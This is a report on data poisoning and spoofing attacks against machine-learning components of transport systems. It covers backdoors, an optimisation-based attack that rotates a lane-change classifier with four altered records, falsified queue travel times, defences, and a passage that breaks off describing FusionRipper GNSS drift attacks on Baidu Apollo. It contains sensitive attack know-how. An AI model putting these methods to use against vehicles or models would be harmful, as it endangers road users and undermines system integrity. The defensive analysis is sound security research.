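# Data poisoning in intelligent transportation systems: data sources, exposed functions and evidence

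## What transport systems learn from data, and how false data reach them

An intelligent transportation system (ITS) consists of vehicles, roads and control centres that use sensing, communication and computing to manage travel. Many of its parts now depend on machine-learning models, which engineers fit to examples instead of programming with explicit rules. A car's vision system learns what a stop sign looks like from labelled pictures, and a traffic centre's forecasting model learns how a queue on one road spreads to the next from past detector readings. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the data a model learns from so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants.

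Transport is exposed to data poisoning because its operators take much of their data from unvetted sources, such as private cars and travellers' phones. Errors in the data also have physical consequences. In their survey of the field, *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Wang, Wang and Ban (2024) point out that a wrong estimate of the queue at a junction leads to poor signal timing and more delay. A wrong travel-time estimate can send drivers onto an already congested road and make the congestion worse.

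### Three sources of data

The survey divides transport data by origin: individual road users, the messages that vehicles exchange, and the infrastructure.

A vehicle with advanced driving functions has to work out where it is (localisation), what surrounds it (perception), what path to take (planning) and how to steer and brake along that path (control). For localisation, it usually combines data from several sensors into one estimate, which is called sensor fusion. These sensors typically include satellite positioning (GNSS, of which GPS is one system), an inertial unit that senses the vehicle's own motion, and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. The vehicle recognises signs and traffic lights mainly through cameras. Because each step uses the output of the one before, an attacker who disrupts perception also disrupts planning. Wang and colleagues find few attacks that target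 planning or control directly. Pedestrians and cyclists also belong to this group, but the survey reports a lack of research on attacks against their data.

V2X ("vehicle-to-everything") is radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment, networks or pedestrians. The main V2X message is the basic safety message, a short, repeated broadcast of a connected vehicle's position, speed and heading. A roadside unit is fixed radio equipment that exchanges messages with passing vehicles. A traffic centre can use the messages the unit receives to time traffic signals.

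False messages take several forms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses a selection of them from VeReMi, a public dataset of labelled basic safety messages. Some vehicles in the dataset repeatedly broadcast one fixed position, some add a constant offset to their true position, and some invent a new position or speed each time. In one variant, every field is correct but the vehicle sends its messages late. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many participants, so that a dozen independent senders seem to report an invented traffic jam.

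On the infrastructure side, detectors measure flow, speed, density and travel time. Operators use these measurements to set signals, spot accidents, and infer present and future flow, speed, queues or travel times from partial data (traffic state estimation and prediction). Wang and colleagues also class crowdsourced navigation as infrastructure. The phones belong to travellers, but the survey places the weakness in the database where a service pools their locations.

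The table lists the functions that each source supports and the case that covers each pairing. In federated learning, vehicles send model updates instead of raw data to a server that combines them. The table lists it under V2X because the updates travel over the network.

| Data source | Data | Function | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles and other road users | Recorded vehicle movements | Classification | Vehicle trajectories: shifting a lane-change classifier |
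| Vehicles and other road users | Satellite positions, motion-sensor readings | Localisation | Satellite and motion sensors: misplacing a vehicle |
| Vehicles and other road users | Camera images, LiDAR scans | Perception | Camera and LiDAR data: hidden triggers in perception models |
| Vehicles and other road users | Driving logs | Prediction and driving decisions | Driving logs: hidden triggers in prediction and control models |
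| V2X messages | Basic safety messages | Signal control | Connected-vehicle messages: misleading traffic signals |
| V2X messages | Model updates, records of past messages | Shared learning and message checking | Vehicle-trained shared models: corrupting federated learning and message checking |
| Infrastructure | Pooled phone locations | Traffic maps | Phone location data: false congestion in traffic maps |
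| Infrastructure | Detector readings | Forecasting | Road detectors: hidden triggers in traffic forecasts |

Three of these titles refer to hidden triggers, which activate backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

The boundaries between the sources are loose. A signal controller is infrastructure, but if it times its green phases from basic safety messages, a car that sends false ones can disrupt it without access to the controller itself. Wang and colleagues also cover functions outside the eight pairings, including variable message signs and electric-vehicle charging.

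### Two meanings of "poisoning"

Security researchers normally use "poisoning" only for attacks on training. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes poisoning, in which an adversary inserts or modifies training samples, from evasion, in which the adversary alters the input to a trained model. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) makes the same distinction for V2X. Wang and colleagues, with what they call "a little abuse of the terminology", apply "data poisoning" to false data at either stage. In this report, decision-time falsification means feeding false data to a system that is already running.

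The double meaning explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Wang and colleagues write that, according to several sources, poisoning attacks on transport have already occurred in practice. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), a survey of how to test and audit self-driving systems, reports no known incident, either in the media or in earlier research. Both can be right, because the first examples Wang and colleagues give are counterfeit satellite signals, replayed LiDAR signals and light shone into cameras, which all act on a running system, whereas *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* counts only attacks on training.

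It makes sense to treat training-time and decision-time attacks together because the same sensor or radio channel can expose a function at both stages, and transport researchers have paid at least as much attention to the running system as to the training set. The survey's summary tables list 22 groups of attacks. They mark six as decision-time, three as training-time and two as either, and give no stage for the other eleven.

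Each attack below is labelled as targeting either training data or live inputs, because the two differ in how long the harm lasts and which defences work. A falsified position stops doing harm soon after the attacker stops sending it, unless somebody has stored it. A poisoned model keeps making errors until its owner notices and retrains it. Cleaning a training set does not stop a false message at a junction, and a plausibility check on incoming messages will not find a backdoor that is already in the model.

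The survey's tables sometimes mislabel the stage at which an attack happens, which is easy to do when one word covers both training and real-time decisions. They list one group of camera attacks as altering labels in training, although the survey's introduction describes part of the same work as shining light into the camera. They list a driving controller with a backdoor only under real-time decisions, although the attacker has to plant the backdoor during training.

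### From live data to training data

Decision-time falsification can also lead to data poisoning. Suppose a signal controller acts on messages from a vehicle that does not exist, and the system logs those messages. Months later, an engineer uses the log to retrain the controller or to train a forecasting model. If no filter has removed the false messages, they become training data, and the attacker has poisoned a model without needing access to the dataset.

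Storing and reusing data in this way is ordinary practice. *Performance Measurement System (PeMS) Data Source*, from California's transport department, Caltrans, describes a system that collects real-time data from nearly 40,000 freeway detectors and keeps more than ten years of it for historical analysis. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes models that search the company's driving logs for problematic scenarios, as part of a "flywheel for ongoing learning and improvement". *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists both stored operational data and training data among the assets that an attacker of a vehicle's vision system might target. These practices make the route possible, but they do not show whether false data would survive the selection and cleaning along the way.

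*Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to an answer. It tested a network that classifies traffic lights as red, yellow or green in CARLA, a driving simulator. The network was trained in one town, where its accuracy was 99.57%. In a second town, where the lights looked different, its accuracy was only 65.51%, so it had to be retrained there. Retraining on clean data raised its accuracy in the second town to 98.25%.

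The attack exploited that retraining. While the car gathered images in the second town, billboards beside some of the lights showed pictures that changed in step with the signal. The attacker did not alter the lights and had no access to the images or their labels, which the experiment assumed to be correct. The network still learned to use the billboard pictures as evidence of the signal's colour. Once the attacker changed which picture went with which colour, accuracy fell to 77% with billboards at 3 of the town's 37 lights, to 62% with 18, and to about 34% with all 37. The network also applied the false association at junctions that had no billboard during training. In a test with the billboards at different places, poisoning three lights still reduced accuracy to 85%.

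This training-time attack enters from the street, and it shows that correct labels offer little protection when the scene itself contains a misleading cue. The experiment covers only part of the route from the street to a deployed model. The billboards did not mislead any running system during the collection phase, and the test used a single simulated classifier, without the filters and reviews that a company might apply to its logs before training its next model.

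*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a more complete example from outside transport, in which an attacker sent innocent-looking emails from a blacklisted address. The emails were therefore labelled as spam, and the spam filter trained on them. Wang and colleagues' survey contains no comparable demonstration on a transport system, so the complete route remains plausible but unproven for transport. Traffic forecasting may be more exposed to it than traffic-light recognition, because nobody labels a forecaster's data by hand and the detector's reading for a given time is treated as the correct answer.

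An attacker can also tamper with a dataset that others download, without doing anything on the road. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (2026) tested this on public collections of point clouds, the three-dimensional scans that LiDAR produces. Developers often enlarge such collections by generating artificial variants of the samples. In these experiments, which used generative networks to make the variants, enlargement could increase the number of poisoned samples rather than dilute them, and the errors carried through to the classifiers.

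### The four parts of an attack

Wang and colleagues describe an attack by its goal, the attacker's knowledge, the attacker's capability and the strategy, and they illustrate all four with a small classifier that tells cars from trucks. Each vehicle is a point on a plane, positioned by features of its motion such as velocity and acceleration. The model, a support vector machine (SVM), separates the two classes with a straight line placed to leave the widest possible gap between them. Only the points nearest the line, called support vectors, determine its position, so a point deep inside the truck cluster can shift a little without moving the line.

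The goal in this example is to move the line so that it misclassifies as many vehicles as possible. The survey sorts the goals of attacks on transport more generally by reach. An attacker may want to harm one road user, for instance by shifting the position that a car computes for itself. Other attacks target a corridor or local area, as when false messages disrupt the signals at a junction. Some target a whole network, typically through a traffic database or forecasting model that many travellers depend on. An attack on one scale can work through another. The car–truck example does not specify the reach, because the harm depends on what the operator does with the classification.

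An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows all of the model and its data, and the survey's example assumes such an attacker. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and must either query the model and learn from its outputs or build a substitute model, attack that, and hope that the same attack works on the original. Grey-box attackers fall in between, but definitions vary. For NIST, a grey-box attacker might know a model's architecture but not its parameters. Ramirez and colleagues use the term for a far stronger attacker, who may know the model and its training data and lacks only knowledge of the defence.

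Of the 22 groups of attacks in the transport survey, 15 assume white-box knowledge throughout. This assumption helps find the worst case but probably overstates what most attackers could do. According to *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, the AI components of self-driving cars are likely to be proprietary, and so black-box to outsiders unless leaked.

Capability covers what the attacker can actually alter: at which stage, how much of the data, and which part of each record. Limits on quantity often take the form of a poisoning budget, which Gupta and Passerone write as

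|Δ| ≤ ε,

where Δ is the set of records that the attacker injects, alters or mislabels, and ε is the largest number allowed. According to Ramirez and colleagues, studies typically keep the poisoned share below 30% of the samples. For a dataset that thousands of vehicles have supplied, even a tenth of that would be a great deal of access. A separate limit governs how far each record may move from its true value, since a truck that reports the acceleration of a racing car invites attention. The attacker in the car–truck example has a budget of one vehicle and can move its point only within a small circle.

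An attacker can change a record's inputs or its label, the answer the model is trained to give. Feature perturbation changes the inputs, such as speeds or positions. The car–truck attack does this at training time. Label flipping changes only the label, so that a truck enters the training set as a car. Ramirez and colleagues cite an experiment on images of handwritten digits in which well-chosen flips raised the classification error sixfold. Wang and colleagues find label flipping relatively rare in transport, however, and judge small changes to features harder to notice.

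Strategy is the method of choosing the changes. In the example, an algorithm searches the circle for the position where the moved point will cause the most errors. Researchers often write such a search as a bi-level problem, in which an outer optimisation chooses the false data and scores each choice by the result of an inner optimisation, the training. The moved point becomes a support vector, replacing another vehicle that had helped determine the line's position. The line shifts, leaving that vehicle and any others between the old and new lines on the wrong side.

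The example is a sketch with no error rate. It also simplifies the mathematics, since in a real SVM a training point on the wrong side of the line would still affect the line's position. However, Ramirez and colleagues report an experiment by Biggio and others that supports the basic claim. In that experiment, again on handwritten digits, a single poisoned sample raised an SVM's error to between 15% and 20%.

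### General damage, chosen victims and backdoors

The attacker in the car–truck example wants to cause as many errors as possible, of any kind. NIST calls this availability poisoning, because it makes the model useless to everyone. Targeted poisoning causes errors in a few particular cases. A haulier, for example, might want one truck to be classified as a car. Gupta and Passerone add subpopulation attacks, which lower accuracy for one group of inputs, such as all trucks of a certain type, while overall accuracy stays high. A classifier with a backdoor would sort cars and trucks correctly, except that it would label any vehicle with a certain unusual pattern of speeds as a car.

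These aims require different amounts of access. Gupta and Passerone argue, based on the poisoning budget, that general degradation usually requires control over much of the data, whereas a targeted attack can succeed with a few well-chosen samples. The one-point SVM attack is an exception, since a simple model can depend on very few records. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data, because the attacker has to plant the pattern and later present it. Patel and colleagues, for example, needed their billboards at both stages.

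Backdoors are also harder to discover than general degradation. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* argues that a generally degraded model is unlikely to reach production, because its poor performance would show in tests. A model with a backdoor performs well on clean data, and its owner does not know what trigger to look for. The same work describes defence against backdoors as an open problem. It recommends that auditors check every production model for them with several detection methods, because none is reliable alone.

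It is uncertain how far any of this applies to vehicles on the road. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* grades evidence on four levels, from a weakness in an algorithm on an unrelated task to a reported flaw in a car in traffic. Five of the six entries in its selection of poisoning and backdoor attacks reach the second level, meaning the attack was shown to work on a relevant task, such as recognising traffic signs, but not in a vehicle. The sixth, a backdoor that caused wrong lane detection, reaches the third level because it was tested on a small experimental vehicle.

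## Vehicle trajectories: shifting a lane-change classifier

A vehicle trajectory records a vehicle's position over time. Traffic engineers train classifiers on trajectories to tell trucks from cars or to recognise manoeuvres. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, attacked an SVM that recognises lane changes. In this white-box, training-time attack, the attacker perturbs features by slightly altering recorded speeds and distances.

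Here the attacker picks a model in advance and tries to make training produce it, whereas the attacker in the car–truck example wanted as many errors as possible.

### The classifier and the target

The classifier computes a score from two features of a vehicle's motion:

score = w₁v + w₂h + b

The lateral velocity is v, and h is the headway (the distance to the vehicle ahead in the same lane). Both are rescaled so that their weights are comparable. A positive score means a lane change. Training on clean data gave w₁ = −7.64 and w₂ = −13.34, so headway had nearly twice the weight of lateral velocity. The classifier found 93% of the lane changes and raised no false alarms. The velocity comes from movement over a tenth of a second and the label comes from a change in the recorded lane number, so the task is probably closer to detecting a lane change under way than to predicting one.

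The attacker's target is equal weights, w₁ = w₂. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker who only maximises errors cannot choose where the boundary ends up, and that some goals depend on its position. Equal weights are a convenient test of whether an attacker can control that position, though it is hard to see who would gain from them. Reaching the target means rotating the boundary by about 15 degrees in the plane of rescaled features. The harm would depend on how many vehicles lie between the old boundary and the new one.

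### The attack as a bi-level problem

Let x stand for all the training data, x̄ for their true values, and θ(x) for the model that training on x produces. In general form, the attacker solves

minimise over x: G(x) = ‖θ(x) − θ*‖²

subject to ‖x − x̄‖ ≤ δ and x ∈ X,

where θ* is the target model, δ limits how far the data may move, and X contains the datasets that are physically possible. The inner problem is the training itself:

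θ(x) minimises g₀(x, θ) subject to gᵢ(x, θ) ≤ 0 for each constraint i.

Some constraints may be equalities. For the lane-change classifier, the outer problem becomes

minimise over x: (w₁ − w₂)²

subject to |x − x̄| ≤ δ, ρ₁ ≤ vᵢ ≤ ρ₂ and ρ₃ ≤ hᵢ ≤ ρ₄ for every record i.

The four bounds ρ keep each speed and headway physically plausible. The weights come from the inner problem, which is ordinary SVM training:

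minimise over w, b, ξ: ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to ℓᵢ(w₁vᵢ + w₂hᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The label ℓᵢ is +1 for a lane change and −1 otherwise. The slack ξᵢ measures how far record i falls short of the margin (the gap around the boundary), and C sets the price of falling short. (The paper prints the inner problem with the unaltered data, which must be a slip, because the attacker's changes would then have no effect on the weights.)

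### The usual gradient, and where it fails

The attacker needs to know how the trained model responds when the data move a little. If training has no constraints and g₀ is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards at least as much as some fixed bowl), there is a standard answer. At the trained solution, the slope of g₀ with respect to θ is zero:

∇_θ g₀(x, θ(x)) = 0.

This holds for every x, so its derivative with respect to x must also be zero:

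∇²_θx g₀ + ∇²_θθ g₀ · (dθ/dx) = 0, and hence dθ/dx = −[∇²_θθ g₀]⁻¹ ∇²_θx g₀.

The chain rule then gives the gradient of the attacker's objective as (dθ/dx)ᵀ ∇_θ G. Suppose a model learns the average of n numbers by minimising ½ Σ(θ − xᵢ)². The second derivative with respect to θ is n and the mixed derivative is −1, so the formula gives dθ/dxᵢ = 1/n, which is how much an average moves when one number rises by one.

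The first line of the derivation may not hold when a constraint binds, because the solution then lies on the constraint's boundary, where the slope of g₀ need not be zero. The constraint balances that slope, as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions describe. An attacker can differentiate the KKT conditions instead, provided that the same constraints continue to bind as the data change. Where a constraint starts or stops binding, θ(x) can have a kink and therefore no gradient.

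Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a one-variable problem. The inner problem is to minimise y subject to y ≥ −x and y ≥ x, so its solution is y = |x|. The attacker starts at x = 0 and wants to maximise x + 2y, which equals x + 2|x|, for x between −1 and 1. This objective has no gradient at zero, only one-sided slopes. A small step t to the right raises it by t + 2t = 3t, and the same step to the left raises it by −t + 2t = t, so the attacker should go right. A method that considered only the constraint y ≥ −x would go left and finish at x = −1, where the objective is 1, instead of at x = 1, where it is 3.

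### Semi-derivative descent

The one-sided slope is called a semi-derivative. For a direction Δx, it is

DG(x)(Δx) = lim (t → 0⁺) [G(x + tΔx) − G(x)] / t.

The method relies on θ(x) being Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in the data moves the solution by at most a fixed multiple K of that change, so θ(x) can have kinks but no jumps.

The attacker finds the semi-derivative of θ(x) by replacing the training problem near its current solution with a small quadratic program. The solution to this program is the rate at which the trained model changes. Constraints that are not binding in the training problem drop out, and binding constraints with a positive multiplier in the KKT conditions stay binding. A binding constraint with a zero multiplier may stay binding or stop binding, depending on the direction Δx, which is why the slopes differ on opposite sides of x.

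A theorem guarantees that this works if the gradients of the binding constraints are linearly independent and the problem curves upwards in the directions that the constraints leave open. The |x| example shows that one-sided slopes can exist where a gradient does not, but the theorem does not cover it, because at zero two constraints bind on a single variable, so their gradients are not linearly independent.

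The attack then repeats five steps:

1. Estimate, for each record, how strongly the objective responds to a small change in a random direction.
2. Select the record with the strongest response.
3. Find the direction in which moving that record lowers the objective fastest.
4. Move the record a short way in that direction.
5. Retrain the model, and stop if the improvement has become negligible or the data have reached a limit.

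The method assumes that training has a single solution. Neural networks often have many, and the authors leave them to future work.

### What four altered records achieved

On the lane-change data, the semi-derivative attack steadily turned the classifier's boundary until the two weights were equal, by which point it had slightly moved four records. A gradient attack based on earlier work approached this target more slowly and stalled after a few iterations.

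The result confirms that an SVM can depend on very few records, but it provides much less evidence about harm. The paper does not give the number of training records or the value of δ, so readers cannot work out what percentage of the records "four" represents or how large a change "slightly" describes. It also does not report the classifier's accuracy after the attack.

An earlier experiment helps explain why the gradient attack stalled. In a doctoral dissertation from the same group, *Data Poisoning Attacks in Transportation and Infrastructure-Enabled Defense Methods*, Wang (2023) attacked an SVM that separates trucks from cars by how much their acceleration and deceleration vary. The SVM's weights were −11.2 and −2.5 when trained on clean data, and the goal was again to make them equal. The semi-derivative attack achieved this by slightly changing six vehicles' records.

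The gradient method stopped too soon. It computes its direction from the records exactly on the edge of the margin, so it cannot compute one if none remain there. It also gave priority to records inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, although moving a record on the edge could have had more effect.

The dissertation also tested an attacker who can add records but not alter existing ones. The semi-derivative method needed nine new records to reach the target, and these lay close to genuine data. MaxLoss, an existing attack that aims at a chosen model, needed only four, but these lay at the extremes of the permitted feature values, where a check for unusual records might well catch them.

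### Does the convergence theorem apply?

The paper's title promises provable convergence. Its theorem states that after k steps

G(x_k) − G(x*) ≤ (1 − σ/L)ᵏ [G(x̄) − G(x*)],

where x* is a dataset that produces the target model. (The main text prints both sides with the opposite sign; the appendix derives the version given here.) If σ/L were 0.1, each step would remove at least a tenth of the remaining gap. L is an upper bound on the curvature of G, and σ is a lower one. The theorem therefore assumes that G is strongly convex as a function of the data.

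Wang and colleagues remark that squaring the distance to the target satisfies this assumption. Squaring makes G strongly convex in the trained model θ, but G need not be convex in x, which the attacker changes, because θ(x) can take whatever shape the training problem gives it. In their own example, the trained solution is |x|, so with a target of 1 the squared distance is (|x| − 1)². This is 0 at x = −1 and x = 1 but 1 at the midpoint, x = 0. A convex function can never be higher at a midpoint than at both ends.

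Another reason an SVM violates the strong convexity assumption is that only its support vectors determine the boundary. In the truck–car experiment, Wang found that small movements of the other records had no effect. G is therefore flat in those directions, but a strongly convex function cannot be flat in any direction. The assumption can fail even without constraints. For example, if one of two numbers rises and the other falls by the same amount, their average stays the same, and so does its squared distance from a target average.

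There are two smaller gaps. The theorem needs a bound on second derivatives, which is hard to reconcile with kinks, where the slope jumps. Its proof also moves the whole dataset in the steepest direction, while the algorithm moves one record at a time and uses random trial directions to choose which one.

The proof therefore does not cover the lane-change attack. The attack reached its target in the experiment, but there is no guarantee that it would reach any other target that some permitted dataset could produce, because a descent method can get stuck on a non-convex problem. If an engineer tests a model with the algorithm and the attack fails, that is only weak evidence that the model is safe, since a better search might still succeed.

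### Who could have altered these trajectories?

Wang and colleagues motivate the attack with crowdsourcing, in which phones and vehicles send their movements to a central service and any malicious user can send false ones. Their test data instead came from NGSIM, a US government programme that collected detailed traffic data for simulation research. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, eight synchronised cameras on top of a 36-storey building filmed about 640 metres of the southbound US 101 freeway in Los Angeles on 15 June 2005. The Federal Highway Administration's *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Vehicle Trajectories and Supporting Data* reports that purpose-built software transcribed the trajectories from the video.

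No vehicle on that road reported its own position, so a driver with a hacked phone could not have falsified a record. An attacker would have had to tamper with the transcription, the published files or a developer's copy. Tampering with a developer's copy seems the easiest, but comparing that copy with the official release would easily reveal the change. ITS DataHub's *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Open Data* also offers the raw and processed video, so anyone can check a suspicious trajectory against it.

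A crowdsourced version of the classifier would be more exposed, but the attack would need to be adapted. The attacker in the experiment could search the whole dataset for the most influential records. Someone with a few phones controls only their own trips, which may all lie far from the boundary and have no influence. Headway is another obstacle because a phone does not measure the distance to the car in front, so the service would have to calculate it from two vehicles' positions or obtain it from another sensor.

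The experiment also treats each record's speed and headway as separate numbers that the attacker can set freely. In a real trajectory, they are linked through the vehicle's position. Velocity is the change in position over a tenth of a second, so a false sideways shift of 5 centimetres at one instant adds 0.5 metres per second to one velocity and subtracts the same amount from the next. A false position along the road changes the vehicle's own headway and that of the vehicle behind. Tiny position errors therefore produce large speed errors, but they also leave a pattern that a consistency check could look for.

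### False travel times and queue length

The group's attack on queue estimation fits the crowdsourcing scenario better. *Data poisoning attacks on traffic state estimation and prediction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents this line of work as a journal article, and the dissertation details the experiments. The attack targets a model that estimates the queue at a traffic light from the travel times of a sample of vehicles, which report wirelessly when they cross one line before the junction and another after it.

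Vehicles that arrive early in the red phase wait longest, and later arrivals wait less. In each signal cycle, the model fits a straight line to travel delay against arrival time,

delay = w × arrival time + b,

with a negative slope w. The line reaches zero at the arrival time −b/w, and the estimated queue length is proportional to that value. Because the model refits the line in every cycle, false reports act on a running system even though they work by corrupting a fit. This makes the attack decision-time falsification, but with the mathematics of training-time poisoning.

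The attacker wants to push the estimate as far as possible from its true value without being conspicuous. Vehicles must keep their order and a minimum time gap. The slope must also stay within known limits, because the rate at which a queue discharges has a minimum and a maximum.

At first the best strategy was to flatten the line by lowering the reported delays near the head of the queue and raising them near the tail. Changing the delays of vehicles at either end tilted the line more than changing those in the middle. At the twelfth iteration the slope reached its upper limit. After that, the attack could only shift the line sideways, and progress slowed.

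The gradient method went wrong here because it kept lowering delays at the head of the queue as if the line's slope could still change. With the slope fixed, lowering any vehicle's delay shifts the line the wrong way, so the method sometimes undid its own progress. It should have raised the delays instead. Raising any one of n vehicles' delays by one second moves the zero point by 1/(n|w|), whichever vehicle it is, so the dissertation's semi-derivatives became nearly equal for all vehicles. Because the gradient formula ignored the constraint that fixed the slope, it was wrong for as long as that constraint was binding, not only exactly at a kink.

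### Defences that look for bad records

Data sanitisation removes suspicious records before training, usually those that lie far from the rest. It works best against crude attacks. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) flipped labels in an image collection and 5% of the labels in a set of insurance claims. Accuracy fell by up to 27% on the images and 22% on the claims. Defences that included statistical anomaly detection and adversarial training restored 15–20% on average.

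Such results provide little evidence about an attack that leaves the labels correct and moves a few records within their normal range. In the truck–car experiment, Wang trained two standard anomaly detectors on clean data: a one-class SVM and an Isolation Forest, which looks for records that a few random splits can separate from the rest. Neither detected the altered vehicles. They would probably miss the four lane-change records too, although the 2025 paper does not test this.

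Robust training keeps the suspicious records but limits what they can do to the model. The dissertation tried three versions against the queue attack:

- **Huber regression** squares small errors, as ordinary regression does, but lets the penalty for large errors grow only in a straight line. A wildly false delay therefore pulls less on the fit. A false delay whose error stays below the threshold pulls as hard as it would in ordinary regression.
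- **TRIM**, a trimming method designed against poisoning, fits the model, keeps the records with the smallest errors, refits on those and repeats. It assumes that false records fit badly. If they have already drawn the line towards themselves, they may fit well, and the method may discard honest records instead.
- **RANSAC**, a subsampling method, fits many models to small random subsets and rejects those that leave too many records as outliers. A slightly altered record falls within the tolerance and counts in favour of the wrong line.

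The results, averaged over more than a hundred simulated signal cycles, match this reasoning. RANSAC hardly reduced the error at any strength of attack. Huber regression and TRIM did not help after 10 or 30 attack iterations, when the changes were still subtle, but reduced the error substantially after more than 50, when the false records had begun to stand out. An attacker who stops early therefore does less damage but evades all three defenses.

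For a classifier, trimming means dropping the records with the largest slack ξᵢ. This would remove an altered record deep inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, but keep one on the margin's edge, where the slack is zero and the influence can be greatest. It would also discard genuine borderline lane changes, which are the most useful for training a classifier. The SVM's own penalty already grows linearly, like Huber's for large errors, but it did not prevent the attack.

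Subsampling is more promising for classification if many models vote. A random half of a large dataset has only about a 6% chance of missing all four altered records, so most models trained on such halves would have at least one in their training data. A random tenth misses all four about 66% of the time. Splitting the data into separate groups limits the effect of the altered records more firmly. With 21 groups and one classifier trained on each, four altered records can affect at most four classifiers, so they cannot overturn a decision on which at least 15 of the 21 agreed. However, each classifier is trained on fewer lane changes and so makes more errors even without poisoning. All records from one vehicle would also have to stay in the same group, since a single false position alters several of them.

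### Checking against a second source

Small changes are hard to find because the defence judges them against the poisoned dataset itself. Wang therefore compared the queue estimates with a second set calculated from wired loop detectors in the road and the signal's timing. Wang used an Isolation Forest to check the difference between the two estimates over three successive cycles. If it raised an alarm, the loop-detector estimate replaced the suspect one.

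This correction did better than the three robust methods at every attack strength. As the number of attack iterations increased from 10 to 110, its average error relative to the unpoisoned model rose only from about 4.5% to 7%. In a separate test against the simulator's true queues, it cut the error from 18% to 14%.

The method detected 60% of the attacked cycles, and 42% of its alarms were false. It was worse at identifying the vehicles responsible: it tagged about a fifth of them, and two-thirds of the vehicles it tagged had not taken part in the attack. With noisier travel times, the correction lowered the error only from 28% to 25%. The method also assumes that the loop-detector data is genuine, but an attacker with access to the detectors could falsify that data.

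A lane-change classifier has no loop detector as a fallback, but its owner can use the attacker's calculation defensively, ranking the training records by semi-derivatives that measure how strongly each one can move the boundary. Because only a few records affect an SVM's boundary, checking the most influential ones against an independent source, such as the NGSIM video, takes far less work than checking them all. An altered record may have changed the influence of its neighbours, so the check should also cover records just outside the margin.

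## Satellite and motion sensors: misplacing a vehicle

In the queue experiment, a second source of data helped to expose false travel times. A self-driving car has several sources of data on its own position, which it combines by sensor fusion. Engineers adopted fusion for accuracy, but many also expected it to defeat GNSS spoofing, in which an attacker transmits counterfeit satellite signals that make a receiver compute a false position. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found in *Drift with Devil* that a gradual attack could still take control of the car's position estimate.

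These are decision-time attacks, which leave the training data alone.

### How sensor fusion works

Each sensor has a different weakness. GNSS gives a global position, but reflected signals and atmospheric delays degrade it. The inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation, from which the vehicle can calculate how far it has moved, but small errors add up over time. A LiDAR locator matches laser scans against a stored map of the road, but it works less well in rain or fog, or when the map is out of date.

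Most systems combine the three with a Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate of the position, x, and the variance of that estimate, P. The filter repeats two steps. It first predicts the new position from the inertial readings, and then corrects the prediction whenever a GNSS or LiDAR position arrives. For a car's position across its lane, the steps are

predict: x⁻ = x + u and P⁻ = P + Q

correct: K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R), x = x⁻ + K(z − x⁻) and P = (1 − K)P⁻.

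Here u is the movement calculated from the inertial readings, and Q is the uncertainty this calculation adds. z is the new position reading, and R is its variance. The gain K, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to z. Real filters also track velocity and orientation, so they use matrices instead of single numbers.

Before correcting, the filter usually tests whether the reading is an outlier. The common chi-squared test rejects a reading if

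(z − x⁻)² / (P⁻ + R) > 3.84,

a limit that genuine readings should exceed only about 5% of the time. The table works through an invented example in which the car is really in the centre of its lane and the prediction is correct.

| | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the prediction, P⁻ | 0.01 m² | 0.16 m² |
| Variance of the GNSS reading, R | 0.04 m² | 0.04 m² |
| Gain, K | 0.2 | 0.8 |
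| Shift caused by a reading that is 0.3 m off | 0.06 m | 0.24 m |
| Largest error that passes the test | 0.44 m | 0.88 m |
| Shift caused by that error | 0.09 m | 0.70 m |

Uncertainty helps the attacker by giving a false reading more weight and letting larger errors pass the test. A sudden jump of 2 metres fails the test in both columns.

A gradual drift can pass the test because the test compares each reading with the current estimate, not the true position. In the low-uncertainty case, a reading 0.44 m off shifts the estimate by 0.09 m. If the variances stay the same, the next reading can be 0.53 m off and still pass.

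Normally, LiDAR corrects such shifts. In the system that Shen and colleagues tested, the LiDAR locator supplies five positions for every one from GNSS. If each of the five removed half of the remaining error, a shift of 9 cm would shrink to 3 mm before the next false reading. However, the filter also tests LiDAR positions for outliers, so once its estimate is far enough from the truth, it rejects the correct LiDAR position.

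### FusionRipper

Shen and colleagues tested their attack, FusionRipper, on the fusion software of Baidu Apollo, a driving system that Baidu was using in robotaxis in China. The software's reported average error was only 5.4 cm. The study assumes that the attacker can follow the target car, track its true position and control the position that the car's GNSS receiver reports, but cannot alter the other sensors or see inside the software. It also assumes that the false readings appear as precise to the filter as genuine ones.

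The car steers to bring its estimated position back to the lane centre, so a false shift to the right sends the real car to the left. Shen and colleagues calculated that a deviation of about 0.9 m takes the car off an ordinary road and one of 2.4 m takes it into the oncoming lane. On a highway, the figures are 1.9 m and 2.9 m.

They first looked for the largest deviation that ten false readings, one per second, could cause at different points in a four-minute recording of a real drive. Fusion provided protection most of the time. In 76% of these ten-second windows, even the most damaging sequence they found moved the estimate less than 0.9 m, but in 14% it moved it more than 2 m. In a synthetic drive without sensor noise, the deviation never exceeded 7.6 cm.

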